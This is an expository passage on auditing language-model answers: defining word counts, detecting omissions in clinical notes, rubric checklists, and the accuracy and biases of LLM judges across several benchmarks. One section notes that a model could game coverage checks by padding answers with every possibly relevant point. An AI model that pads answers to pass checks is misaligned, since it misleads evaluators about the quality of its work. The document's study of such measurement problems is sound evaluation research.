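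> Write 450 to 550 words. Anything between spaces or line breaks counts as one word. The count includes headings, lists and in-text citations, but not code blocks or the reference list.

Vasileva's prompts already define a word this way and give "state-of-the-art" and "don't" as examples of single words. The prompts for an exact number of sentences don't define a sentence, but they could specify that list numbers and decimal points don't end one. Asking for a number of lines or list items is often easier, because a program can find these more reliably.

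Longer instructions may have a cost, however. Zhan and colleagues compared four ways of asking nine models for the same number of words.

| Wording | Answers with the right number |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 54.9% |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words. | 48.2% |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N. | 36.7% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 33.8% |

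The program applied the same rule each time, so the wording alone caused the drop. It therefore seems sensible to put the number first, in a short sentence, and the definitions after it. The experiment did not test definitions, so their effect on compliance is uncertain.

To compare models fairly, an auditor should give them all the same wording, but the ranking may still depend on the wording chosen. When Zhan and colleagues changed the instruction to "Use no word count except N", Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first to fifth among 11 models.

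An auditor can count the words in a finished answer in several reasonable ways and see whether the verdict changes, since it is too late to add definitions to the user's prompt. The hotel answer has between 110 and 132 words, depending on whether the program splits at spaces or uses `\w+`, and on whether the labels count. It meets a limit of 150 and breaks a limit of 100 by any of these counts. If the limit is 120, the auditor should report the counts with and without the labels and explain that the verdict depends on whether the labels count.

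## How can an audit find what an answer left out?

A coverage check may have to establish that something is missing from an answer, whereas a word count uses only the words on the page. The difficulty depends on what the prompt requires. Some prompts specify a point that must appear, such as the summary in the hotel prompt. Others set a number of points without specifying which ones, such as "name three side effects of this drug". The hardest to check require a complete answer but don't list what it should contain. The hotel prompt is also of this kind, because the summary must cover the key points of the reviews and the user hasn't said what they are. Someone has to read the ten reviews and list their key points before anyone can check whether the summary left one out.

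An auditor can prove that an answer includes a point by quoting one sentence. To establish that a point is missing, like the summary in the hotel answer, the auditor has to search the whole answer for every way the model could have worded that point. There is then nothing to quote, so the auditor can only name the missing point precisely enough for someone else to look for it too.

Language models find absences particularly hard to detect. *AbsenceBench* tested this by giving models an original document and an edited copy side by side. According to a summary in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the models scored between 86.2% and 99.5% at finding insertions, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9% when they had to find deletions. The suggested explanation is that models work by relating pieces of text to one another, and a gap contains no text to relate. Models did better when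 markers showed where text was missing, which supports this explanation. An auditor can't add such markers without already knowing where the gaps are.

### Matching words or judging meaning

A program can search an answer for keywords, or a judge can decide whether the answer makes the point in any words. Both methods can go wrong in both directions. Suppose a hotel summary has to mention that guests complained about noise. The program looks for "noise" or "noisy", and the judge reads the reviews and the summary. (The examples are invented.)

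| Checker | Text in the summary | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Program | "Nobody complained about noise." | False pass: the keyword is there, but the text denies the point |
| Program | "Thin walls and a rattling air conditioner kept guests awake." | False fail: the point is there without the keyword |
| Judge | "Some guests were unhappy with their rooms." | False pass: the judge knows about the noise from the reviews and reads it into a vague sentence |
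| Judge | A long paragraph on breakfast that mentions "a night of listening to next door's television" | False fail: the judge overlooks half a sentence in an unexpected place |

The judge's errors are harder to predict and to fix, because they may not recur on the next run.

*Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) compared word-based and meaning-based measures on answers to legal questions. Two older measures, ROUGE-L and BLEU, count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer. They correlated with lawyers' assessments at only 0.11 and 0.12. The paper's own method, DeCE, has a judge compare the meaning of the two texts point by point, and it correlated at 0.78. The comparison favors DeCE somewhat, because the lawyers also assessed the answers point by point. Word overlap is also a cruder test than a search for well-chosen keywords. Still, the gap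 is large enough to suggest that meaning is the better test unless the prompt asks for an exact word.

### Missing facts in clinical notes

The most detailed evidence on omissions comes from medicine. AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note, which a judge can compare with the transcript. Omissions are the most common fault in these notes, making up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors in three published audits by people. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* describes a test of whether judges can find omissions.

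The researchers first needed notes that were certainly missing a known fact. They couldn't use clinicians' existing notes as the standard, because all 98 they audited differed materially from the matching transcripts. Instead, a model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and three further model calls checked the list. The researchers used the lists to repair the notes and then removed one fact at a time. To test the extraction, they ran it on consultations whose facts people had already listed, and it recovered 646 of 650.

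Facts were difficult to remove from the notes because 32% of the 1,791 facts appeared in more than one place. The researchers tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact, and a panel of models rejected 55 of the results (44%), mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally. Partial removals, which deliberately left a trace, failed less often (25%). The researchers discarded the rejected notes.

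The main test used 293 notes with an omission, 202 with an added or altered statement, and 112 clean notes. Eight versions of a judge assessed them. The versions differed in whether the judge had to check completeness as well as accuracy, whether it gave a yes/no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it ran once or eight times.

The researchers first measured how often a judge scored a flawed note below the clean version of the same note, counting ties as half, so random guessing would score 0.5. The eight versions of the judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered statements, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Human reviewers may not have this weakness. In an earlier study of AI-drafted messages to patients, physicians caught about a quarter to a third of both omissions and factual errors, but that was a different task, so the comparison is only suggestive.

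In practice, the judge has to decide whether to flag a single note without a clean version to compare it with. Its detection rate is the share of flawed notes it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean notes it flags. The best version of the judge with a false-alarm rate of 10% or less flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

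### Why a detection rate needs a false-alarm rate

One of the other methods in the study flagged 99.0% of the notes with omissions, but it also flagged 98.7% of the clean notes, so it did little better than flagging every note. A model had extracted about 62 facts from each transcript, and the method flagged any note that did not fully cover all of them. Normal notes don't cover them all.

Changing the instructions can also raise the detection rate mainly by making the judge flag more notes, whether or not they have omissions. When the researchers told the yes/no judge to check completeness as well as accuracy, and ran it eight times, it flagged 42.3% of the notes with omissions instead of 9.6%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 7.4% to 32.1%.

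Composo, the company that ran the study, uses a judge in its own product. The judge's instructions included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting this line did not help, but replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 16.4% to 25.6%, while the false-alarm rate stayed at 12.1%. Even then, the judge could barely distinguish a note with an omission from its clean version.

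### What helped the judges find omissions

Asking "Is anything missing?" gives a judge nothing specific to look for. The researchers got better results by turning this question into a series of checks on whether a particular fact was present:

1. A model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, about 39 on average.
2. Another call removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance.
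3. The judge decides separately whether each fact is in the note, and takes a second look at any that seem to be absent.
4. The system flags the note if a fact graded as critical is absent.

The four-step method flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the clean ones. A second method put the listing and checking into one long prompt written by an automatic prompt optimizer. With enough room to reason and a majority vote over three runs, it flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the clean ones. It cost about $0.05 per note, compared with $0.45 for the four-step method. But its flag was only a score below 10 out of 10, whereas the four-step method identifies the missing fact, which makes its flags much easier to check.

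The following table shows what these rates would mean for 1,000 notes if 100 of them had an omission.

| Method | Omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag unless all 62 or so facts are covered | 99 of 100 | 888 of 900 | 10% |
| Yes/no judge told to check completeness, eight runs | 42 of 100 | 289 of 900 | 13% |
| One long prompt | 37 of 100 | 56 of 900 | 40% |
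| Four steps | 25 of 100 | 24 of 900 | 51% |

Flagging notes with the first method is no more informative than picking them at random. The last two methods are useful but still miss most omissions.

The list of facts accounts for only part of the improvement. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its result on pairs of notes rose from 0.570 to 0.634. With a separate verdict on each fact, it reached 0.786. How the verdicts were combined also mattered. One missing fact among about 38 barely changes an average, so average coverage was 0.953 for clean notes and 0.929 for notes with omissions. On one part of the data, flagging notes by average coverage caught 7.6% of omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% with the same verdicts and the same false-alarm rate.

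The rule depends on deciding which facts are critical. Extending it to facts of medium importance caught 59.0% of omissions but flagged 35.7% of clean notes, because good notes often leave such facts out. Two models that graded the importance of the same details without written guidance agreed poorly, with a kappa of only 0.177. A different pair reached 0.662 with guidance.

Both methods failed when a fact was missing from its main place but still appeared elsewhere. The four-step method flagged none of the 57 such notes, and the long prompt flagged four. Whether these count as omissions is debatable. If a prompt asks only that an allergy be mentioned, a mention anywhere is enough, and the right verdict is "confirmed". If the allergy has to be in a particular section, the check should name that section. In 55 of 61 cases in the full collection where a fact was missing from its main place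 but appeared elsewhere, the remaining mention was under a different heading.

The improvement may partly reflect the test's design, because the four-step method resembles the way the researchers built the test. They point out that a simpler method with its own prompts did about as well on pairs of notes. They also point out that a physician sided with the four-step method in all ten cases they selected where its result differed from an ordinary judge's. But the physician was one of the researchers, and Composo sells evaluation tools.

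The rates also changed on 261 notes from commercial scribes. The four-step method flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of those without one. The long prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of these false alarms may be real omissions that the earlier review missed. After the researchers reset the long prompt's threshold, it flagged 32.2% of the notes with a verified omission and 5.2% of those without one. A threshold that works on artificial omissions therefore needs recalibrating on real ones.

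An audit that looks for omissions also needs a check for false statements. The four-step method's coverage score did poorly on added or altered statements (0.661), because a note can include every required fact and also an invented one.

When a prompt names its required points, the auditor already has a list and can check each point separately. When a prompt asks for completeness without saying what that includes, the auditor faces the same difficulty as the clinical judges.

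### Is the checklist itself complete?

A judge can't record that an answer missed a point if that point isn't on the checklist. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* with GAMUT, a benchmark from Meta. It has 1,813 questions that people might ask about something they see through smart glasses, such as what a dish is, what its key ingredients are and how to prepare it. The user doesn't list the points a complete answer needs, so the benchmark has to supply them.

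GAMUT's criteria have two levels. The first describes how the parts of a good answer belong together and how important each part is (answer-critical, valuable or context). Fixed rules then turn this description into the second level, a set of simple checks for a judge.

| Part of the answer | Example | Resulting checks |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fact | The name of the dish | One check |
| Strict list, with every item required | The core ingredients | One check per item |
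| Flexible list, with enough items required | Dishes that use a certain ingredient | "At least N of the following", plus extra credit for wider coverage |
| Process | How to prepare the dish | One check per step, plus checks on the order |
| Relationship | Why a lead-based glaze runs during firing | One check for the related thing and one for each aspect of the connection |

A flexible list suits a prompt that asks for a number of points without saying which ones. If seven dishes are acceptable and two are enough, the answer-critical check requires any two. Seven less important checks each give credit for one dish. If the list has more than seven items, a few checks with higher thresholds replace the individual ones to keep the checklist from getting too long.

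A list of acceptable examples keeps an audit from failing an answer for choosing different examples from the checklist's author, but only if the list includes all the reasonable choices. According to Chen and colleagues, naming a dish outside the list of seven neither helps nor hurts an answer. An answer that names only two dishes, both valid but unlisted, would therefore fail the answer-critical check.

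To make the lists more complete, a model checks the first draft of the criteria for "missing siblings", the term used in its instructions. For example, if the draft tests only the second step of a procedure, the model marks the procedure as incomplete. It then researches the question from scratch, so that the draft does not limit its search, and looks for all the steps. Finally, it rebuilds the criteria from the valid parts of the draft and the new material. A second round of this changed little. Trained annotators then revised the checks by hand, and the team repeated both the model and human reviews.

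The final checklists average 15.2 checks per question. Nearly all the questions (98%) need at least one part more complex than a simple fact, and 86% need a flexible list. A checklist of individually required facts would therefore be wrong for most questions, because it would require particular examples or leave out the order of steps.

The judge distinguishes missing points from contradicted ones, and also allows for points that an answer partly covers. Each level of importance gets a score:

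score = (met + 0.5 × partly met − 2 × contradicted) / (met + partly met + missing + 2 × contradicted)

An answer that meets six of ten checks and leaves out the other four points scores 6/10 = 0.60. If it contradicts one of those four points instead of leaving it out, it scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 3 + 2) = 0.36. The overall score weights answer-critical checks at 0.6, valuable ones at 0.3 and context at 0.1.

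Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 14 models, at 58.7%. It met 55.2% of the checks, missed 29.2% and contradicted 4.1%. The weakest model, Llama 3.2 11B, missed 68.3% and contradicted 8.3%. Every model missed more checks than it contradicted, but distinguishing the two still affected the scores. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL 235B met almost the same share of checks (39.5% and 39.4%), yet they scored 42.6% and 33.0%, mainly because Qwen contradicted nearly twice as many.

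Some of the missing points were due to poor vision rather than incomplete knowledge. A model that can't recognize a dish will probably leave out its ingredients too. When the questions named the object instead of showing a picture of it, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73.7%.

When Claude Opus 4.8 replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, it ranked the 14 models in the same order, and its scores were within 1.8 points of Gemini's. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on which of these two judges applies the checks. It doesn't show that the checklists are complete, because both judges used the same ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro also drafted the criteria, which may favor it if the lists contain the facts it tends to find and mention. The human revisions reduce this risk, but using a second judge doesn't remove it.

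### Do coverage checks reward long answers?

A coverage check tests only whether a point is present, so a model can improve its chances of passing by mentioning everything that might be relevant. An answer that buries the eight points a user needs among 24 others still passes all eight checks.

An audit can find omissions by measuring *recall*, the share of the required points that an answer covers. It can also measure *precision*, the share of the answer's own statements that are correct and relevant. Yu and colleagues measure the two separately in DeCE, using 224 legal questions. Each question has a reference answer by an expert, and the information in it is divided into required and merely helpful. To measure recall, a judge turns the required information into checks and applies them to the model's answer. To measure precision, the judge splits the model's answer into separate points and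 compares each with the whole reference answer.

One example concerns the expert statements a patient must submit when suing for medical malpractice in Minnesota. The model's answer met three of the four required criteria, for a recall of 0.75. The reference supported four of the answer's six points, for a precision of 0.67.

Experts who reviewed all 979 of DeCE's criteria changed 11.95%, discarded 0.7% and added 2.0%, so the judge had found most of what was in the reference answers. But if an expert left an important point out of a reference answer, the criteria would usually lack it too.

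Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had a median recall of about 1 but a median precision of about 0.42. A smaller Llama model that the researchers had trained on legal texts had lower recall but a precision of about 0.50. The larger models may have padded their answers, but these scores don't prove it. Legal questions often have several valid lines of argument, and DeCE counts a correct citation as unsupported if the reference answer lacks it. DeCE's precision scores also correlated less closely with the experts' scores (0.69) than its recall scores did (0.80).

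*LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) describes a related method that deals with irrelevant material directly. A model divides an answer into separate statements, labels them, and adds any missing points to the list. The scores are:

precision = correct / (correct + irrelevant)

recall = correct / (correct + missing)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. Yu and colleagues instead use F2, which gives more weight to recall:

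F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

Here is how these formulas would score two invented answers to a question with eight required points.

| Answer | Recall | Precision | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers six points and adds nothing irrelevant | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Covers all eight and adds 24 irrelevant points | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

The padded answer has higher recall. Both combined scores rank it lower, although F2 penalizes the padding less. A lawyer who must not miss a point may still prefer the padded answer, so reporting precision and recall separately is better than relying on either formula.

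GAMUT has no penalty for length, but it discourages guessing. A correct guess about something the answer would otherwise miss gains one point, while a wrong guess that contradicts the criteria loses two. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only if the model is right more than about two-thirds of the time. True but irrelevant statements don't lower the score, and neither do false ones on subjects that no check covers.

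In an audit of explicit requirements, extra material is a failure only if the user asked for a short or focused answer. Otherwise, the auditor can report it alongside the verdicts without changing them. A user who wants to prevent padding can set a limit, such as the two-sentence limit in the hotel prompt, or ask the model to choose. If the user asks for the most common complaint, a summary that lists all five complaints without ranking them doesn't meet the requirement.

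## How often is a second model right about a single check?

Researchers test a judge by giving it an answer and one check, then comparing its verdict with a reference label, which is the verdict that people or a group of models have settled on. The judge's accuracy is the share of its verdicts that match the labels. A judge can score well just by favoring "met", because answers usually meet most of their requirements. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, tested five judges on 6,853 checks that physicians had already decided. The physicians had marked 77% of them as met, so a judge that said "met" every time would be right 77% of the time. Some of the larger open models were less extreme but still said "met" too often. They were almost always right about met requirements but did badly on unmet ones.

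Balanced accuracy exposes such judges, because it gives both kinds of requirement the same weight:

balanced accuracy = (share of met requirements confirmed + share of unmet requirements caught) / 2

A judge that marks every requirement as "met" has a balanced accuracy of (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%, no better than guessing. Suppose another judge confirms 98% of met requirements and catches 60% of unmet ones. If 77% of the requirements are met, its plain accuracy is 89% and its balanced accuracy is 79%.

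### Checks that judges disagree about

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, built a test of 3,486 checks from existing benchmarks, including the harder half of InFoBench. They started with 20,685 checks that people had written or verified, and had open models answer the prompts. Models also did most of the labeling:

1. Four judges assess each answer against its whole checklist. If all four agree on a check, it drops out of the test.
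2. The same four judges re-examine the disputed checks and give reasons. If they now agree, the check goes into the easy part of the test (2,034 checks).
3. For the rest, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the judges' reasons and decide. If these two agree, the check goes into the hard part (1,452 checks). If not, it drops out.

Two people then labeled a sample of 160 checks, and their labels matched the models' in 85.0% of cases. The table below gives the balanced accuracy of several judges.

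| Judge | Easy part | Hard part |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| o3 | Not tested | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not tested | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Not tested | 72.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not tested | 55.7% |

GPT-4o, which has been a common judge in published benchmarks, scored 56.0% on the hard part. That part contains only checks that four judges disagreed about twice, so its figures are not everyday error rates. Even the easy part leaves out every check on which the judges agreed the first time. Only about one in six of the original checks remained after selection.

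The selection also affects the ranking. For each check in the hard part, at least one of the four judges must have been wrong, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of those judges. By contrast, o3 helped to write the labels, so its 84.8% partly measures agreement with itself. If people disagree with 15% of the labels, a judge that always agreed with people would score about 85%, close to o3's score.

Judges can do far better on a simple check without this selection. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) studied whether a user's side requirements are kept when software condenses a long conversation. GPT-5.4's verdicts matched a person's labels in all 50 cases, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's matched in 48. Fifty cases are too few to rule out an error rate of a few percent.

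Pan and colleagues also sorted their checks by type. These figures are plain accuracy over the easy and hard parts together.

| Type of check | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format structure | 75.9% | 86.1% | 66.8% | 84.9% |
| Quantity limit | 78.6% | 86.6% | 68.7% | 88.6% |
| Order of elements | 80.0% | 94.7% | 61.3% | 89.3% |
| Required content | 77.1% | 86.8% | 72.3% | 80.6% |
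| Forbidden content | 80.4% | 87.8% | 71.4% | 83.9% |
| Role or persona | 71.1% | 81.6% | 72.0% | 77.6% |
| All types | 77.5% | 86.2% | 71.2% | 81.4% |

Pan and colleagues' figures show that format structure was difficult for Qwen3-235B and GPT-4o, though they describe it as difficult for all four judges. The other two did better: gpt-oss-120b was about as accurate on format as on other checks, and o3-mini was more accurate on format. The choice of judge mattered more than the type of check. On quantity limits, o3-mini was 20 points more accurate than GPT-4o, perhaps because a reasoning model can count the items before it answers.

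The format category is also broader than its name suggests. One of its checks is whether a text has the form of a script for a travel video, which is partly a matter of taste. Persona checks, such as whether a model wrote like a painfully shy 11-year-old girl, depend even more on taste, and three of the four judges had below-average accuracy on them.

### Research reports and coding records

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents RuVerBench, a test with 2,458 checks, all labeled by people. The checks cover much longer material than a chatbot's usual answer. Of these, 1,615 concern research reports, which average 7,100 tokens. The other 843 concern the records of coding agents, models that work on a software project over many steps. A record contains the agent's messages, its commands and their results, and averages 49,400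 tokens.

Two groups of annotators labeled all the checks separately and agreed on 90.4% of them. The researchers then reread the text to settle each disagreement. Of 18 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest balanced accuracy on research reports (94.7%), and GPT-5.4 had the highest on coding records (89.4%). Measured against the final labels, the two human groups averaged 94.5% and 90.5%.

The best judges therefore seem about as reliable as people on average, but the two groups of people differed widely. On coding records, the hired annotators scored 94.8% and the researchers' internal group 86.2%, so GPT-5.4 did better than the internal group and clearly worse than the annotators. The comparison also favors people, because whenever both groups agreed, their verdict became the final label. On research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human average without this advantage.

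These results apply to well-written checks, because Peng and colleagues removed checks that were subjective, depended on missing information or combined several independent conditions. Accuracy will probably be lower if such checks stay in the list.

A judge's overall score is also a poor guide to its accuracy on a particular kind of check. On research reports, GPT-5.4 reached 95.1% on format checks but only 86.4% on logic checks. On coding records, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 87.8% on planning checks and 72.1% on tool-use checks. Long records were especially hard for small models. Qwen3.5-9B scored 88.1% on the reports, within seven points of the best judge, but only 71.6% on the coding records.

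Even a judge with high balanced accuracy can wrongly fail many requirements if most of them are met. The coding agents had met 698 of the 843 requirements. Suppose a judge is right 89.4% of the time on both met and unmet requirements. It would catch about 130 of the 145 real failures but also fail 74 requirements that the agents had met. More than a third of its 204 negative verdicts would be wrong, so someone should check the evidence before acting on one.

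### Newer models

A newer judge isn't necessarily more accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three fast, lower-priced models on two sets of yes/no checks. One set came from RiceChem, a collection of chemistry answers judged by a teaching assistant. The other came from HealthBench, where the verdict on each check was the majority view of human raters.

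| Judge | RiceChem | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.8% | 70.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76.1% | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 79.2% | 76.4% |

These are plain accuracies, so they aren't directly comparable with RuVerBench's scores, but they are low for recent models. The labels may be part of the reason, because one teaching assistant's verdict is less certain than a label produced by two groups and reviewed in a third step. The checks may also be harder to interpret. Rao and Callison-Burch repeated the test with higher-priced models from the same companies and with more reasoning, and their main conclusions did not change. They did not test flagship models such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

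They also tested Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted verdict but writes no explanation. It scored 81.0% on RiceChem and 77.1% on HealthBench, about the same as the language models. Across all their tests, including ones with graded criteria, the language models cost 16 to 325 times as much as Jev.

Other recent results are much better. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.3, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.5 scored between 94.8% and 100% with a basic prompt. Because accuracy varies so widely among models of similar age, an auditor can't assume a published figure will hold for a different set of checks.

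### Accepting half an answer and demanding too much

Peng and colleagues read the strongest judges' mistakes and found two main kinds. In the first, *partial satisfaction*, a judge accepts an answer that meets only part of the requirement. For example, one check required a table row to include a study's title, a statistical test and a point about industry diversification. The row had the market, the study period and the main conclusion. Qwen3.5-27B passed it, apparently because the row existed and contained relevant information.

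The opposite mistake is *requirement expansion*, in which a judge adds a demand that the check doesn't make. One report described filters that stop a coding assistant from copying public code. Claude Opus 4.7 failed the report because it did not explicitly call the filters a necessary safeguard, although the human label was positive.

Partial satisfaction produces false passes. In the hotel audit, for example, a judge might pass check 3 because nine of the ten reviews are one sentence long. Requirement expansion produces false fails, as when a judge fails check 4 because CUSTOMER 3 praises the room without sounding enthusiastic.

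Some mistakes fit neither description neatly. One check required a coding agent to write to the user in Chinese. The agent wrote in English, and DeepSeek V4 Pro passed it because the user had written in English. The model applied a generally sensible rule, matching the user's language, instead of the check's requirement.

The same judge can be strict on one kind of material and lenient on another. GPT-5.4 was strict about coding records, where it often treated optional steps as compulsory, but more permissive about research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 overlooked missing steps in coding records but was strict about facts and formatting in reports. An auditor therefore can't correct for a judge's strictness with one fixed adjustment.

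### One check per call or the whole list?

Sending a judge the whole checklist at once is cheaper than sending each check separately with another copy of the answer. Pan and colleagues compared the two methods on part of their test, with and without written reasoning before the verdict. The table shows balanced accuracy.

| Method | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One check per call, with reasoning | 77.4% | 82.2% |
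| One check per call, without reasoning | 69.0% | 75.5% |
| Whole list, with reasoning | 69.9% | 70.4% |
| Whole list, without reasoning | 61.0% | 63.4% |

Separate calls were 7 to 12 points more accurate. Different judges also agreed more closely when they used separate calls. With the quickest method, which was to check the whole list without reasoning, three judges' final scores for one model differed by up to 25 points. But the test exaggerates the advantage in accuracy, because it contains only checks that four judges, including GPT-4.1, had already disagreed about when they read the whole list. On the hard part alone, the gap with reasoning was about five points for Qwen2.5-32B and four for GPT-4.1.

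RuVerBench doesn't have this bias, and it shows that the effect of grouping checks depends on the material. On research reports, putting four checks in one call changed the balanced accuracy of six judges by between −1.9 and +0.8 points. On coding records, all six lost accuracy with four or five checks per call. With five, GLM-5.1 lost 35.4 points and Kimi K2.6 lost 19.7. Peng and colleagues suggest this happens because the judge has to find evidence for several decisions in the same very long text.

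The exact losses are uncertain because this experiment used a fifth of the benchmark, and its coding records probably contained only about 30 unmet requirements. One judge, GPT-OSS-120B, lost 9.5 points with two checks per call but gained 6.6 with three, which is hard to explain except by chance.

Small judges may also become too lenient when they read a whole list. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared judging each check in a separate call with judging the whole list in one call. Accuracy, measured as agreement with the majority vote of three stronger models, was lower with the single call in seven of eight settings. Given the whole list, Qwen2.5-3B marked more checks as met at every position, especially near the beginning and in the middle. The larger GPT-OSS-20B changed much less.

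Judging each check in a separate call may cost less than the number of calls suggests. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, answers had about five checks each on average, but judging the checks separately cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as sending the whole list at once. At that price, separate calls are a sensible default for long texts and small judge models.

### How other checks change a verdict

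The verdict on one check should depend only on the prompt, the answer and that check. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that it also depends on which other checks are in the same call. The researchers call this *rubric interference* and test for it in four ways:

- Expansion compares the verdict on a check alone with the verdict on it in a full list.
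- Subsetting compares a shorter list with a longer one that contains it.
- Reordering puts the same checks in a different order.
- Noise injection adds checks from unrelated conversations.

On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 88.7% of checks whether it judged them alone or in a list. All the verdicts matched for only 36% of answers. This lower figure follows largely from the 88.7% rate, because ten independent checks that each matched at that rate would all match only about 30% of the time.

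For Qwen3-32B, reordering the list of checks changed about 10% of verdicts, and adding unrelated checks changed about 11%. Random variation can't account for these changes, because every judge gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when the researchers repeated the same call.

For yes/no checks, most of the harm from combining checks in one call seems to come from adding the second check. Qwen3-32B agreed with its separate verdicts 89.5% of the time with two checks in the call and 88.4% with eight. But on ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions for which the judge gives grades, the average difference between the separate and combined grades rose from 0.20 to 0.36 points as the number of checks went from two to eight.

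This interference probably occurs because a model writes its assessments one after another, and each can draw on the earlier ones. For example, Qwen3-14B assessed a short answer about business ethics that cited no source. When it checked only factual support, it gave the answer 3 out of 5 and commented that the concept was accurate but lacked a citation. When it checked factual support as part of a list, it gave the answer a 2 and wrote that it offered no evidence at all. The grade for understanding the question, which came first in the list, rose from 3 to 4. Since one grade fell and the other rose, interference doesn't simply make the judge more lenient.

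The proposed remedy, Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment (SARA), trains a judge to handle each check in a list as it would handle that check alone:

1. The judge assesses an answer against a list and writes one passage for each check.
2. A slowly updated copy of the judge processes each passage with only the matching check in its prompt, and calculates how likely each word would be.
3. Training moves the judge's own word probabilities closer to the copy's.

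The training also shuffles the lists and sometimes adds unrelated checks. A separate term in the training objective preserves the layout of the verdicts. The training needs no human labels, because it uses the judge's own separate assessments as the standard.

SARA worked best on graded checks. On ResearchQA, the share of answers for which every grade matched rose from 22% to 59% for Qwen3-8B. On HealthBench's yes/no checks, it rose from 22% to 34% for the same model and stayed at 36% for Qwen3-32B. When Qwen3-14B reasoned at length before answering, its share on ResearchQA rose only from 22% to 29%, compared with 23% to 52% in its ordinary mode. The long reasoning mixed several checks in one paragraph, so the training method could not separate them cleanly.

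More consistent verdicts aren't always more accurate. The researchers compared the judges with GPT-4.1 on HealthBench and describe agreement with it as preserved or improved after SARA training. Agreement rose for three of the four judges, but Qwen3-8B's agreement on combined lists fell from 77.3% to 73.1%. Before training, Qwen3-8B had agreed with GPT-4.1 less often on separate checks (72.9%) than on lists. SARA made its verdicts on lists more like its verdicts on separate checks, which seems to have made them less accurate.

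### Should the judge explain first?

In Pan and colleagues' comparison, having the judge reason before giving its verdict raised balanced accuracy by 6.7 to 9.0 points. The usual explanation is that the judge has to find evidence first. In the hotel audit, a judge that goes through the reviews one by one is more likely to find the second sentence from CUSTOMER 7.

Zhang and colleagues got a different result when they compared explaining before the verdict, explaining after it and not explaining at all. Explaining after the verdict was the most accurate in five of eight settings. It also produced explanations that fit the verdict better than explaining first did in seven of eight. They suggest that a weak judge may write a faulty explanation and then follow it to a wrong verdict.

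Differences between the judges probably explain much of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues used two judges. The smaller had 3 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as Pan and colleagues' Qwen model. The other, GPT-OSS-20B, is a reasoning model and can work through a check before it writes the verdict or the explanation. Putting the verdict first also made the judges mark more requirements as met, so they correctly identified more of the met requirements and fewer of the unmet ones. That may not suit an auditor who mainly wants to find failures.

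### Strict and flexible instructions

Peng and colleagues tested two prompts on a fifth of RuVerBench, one for each kind of mistake they describe. The strict prompt was meant for judges that accept partial answers, and it allowed a pass only if the answer met the requirement explicitly and completely. The flexible prompt was meant for judges that add demands, and it told them to accept different wording with the same meaning. The table shows the change in balanced accuracy on coding records, in points, with the judges in order of their original scores.

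| Judge | Strict prompt | Flexible prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −9.2 | −2.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.0 | −8.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | −4.6 | −4.1 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +2.8 | +1.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +8.5 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +11.8 | −5.2 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges are more sensitive to wording, but their results better support the claim that no wording suits every judge. The two weakest of the six judges gained most from the strict prompt, while Kimi K2.6, the strongest, lost 9.2 points with it. The effects were smaller on research reports, between −4.0 and +2.4 points.

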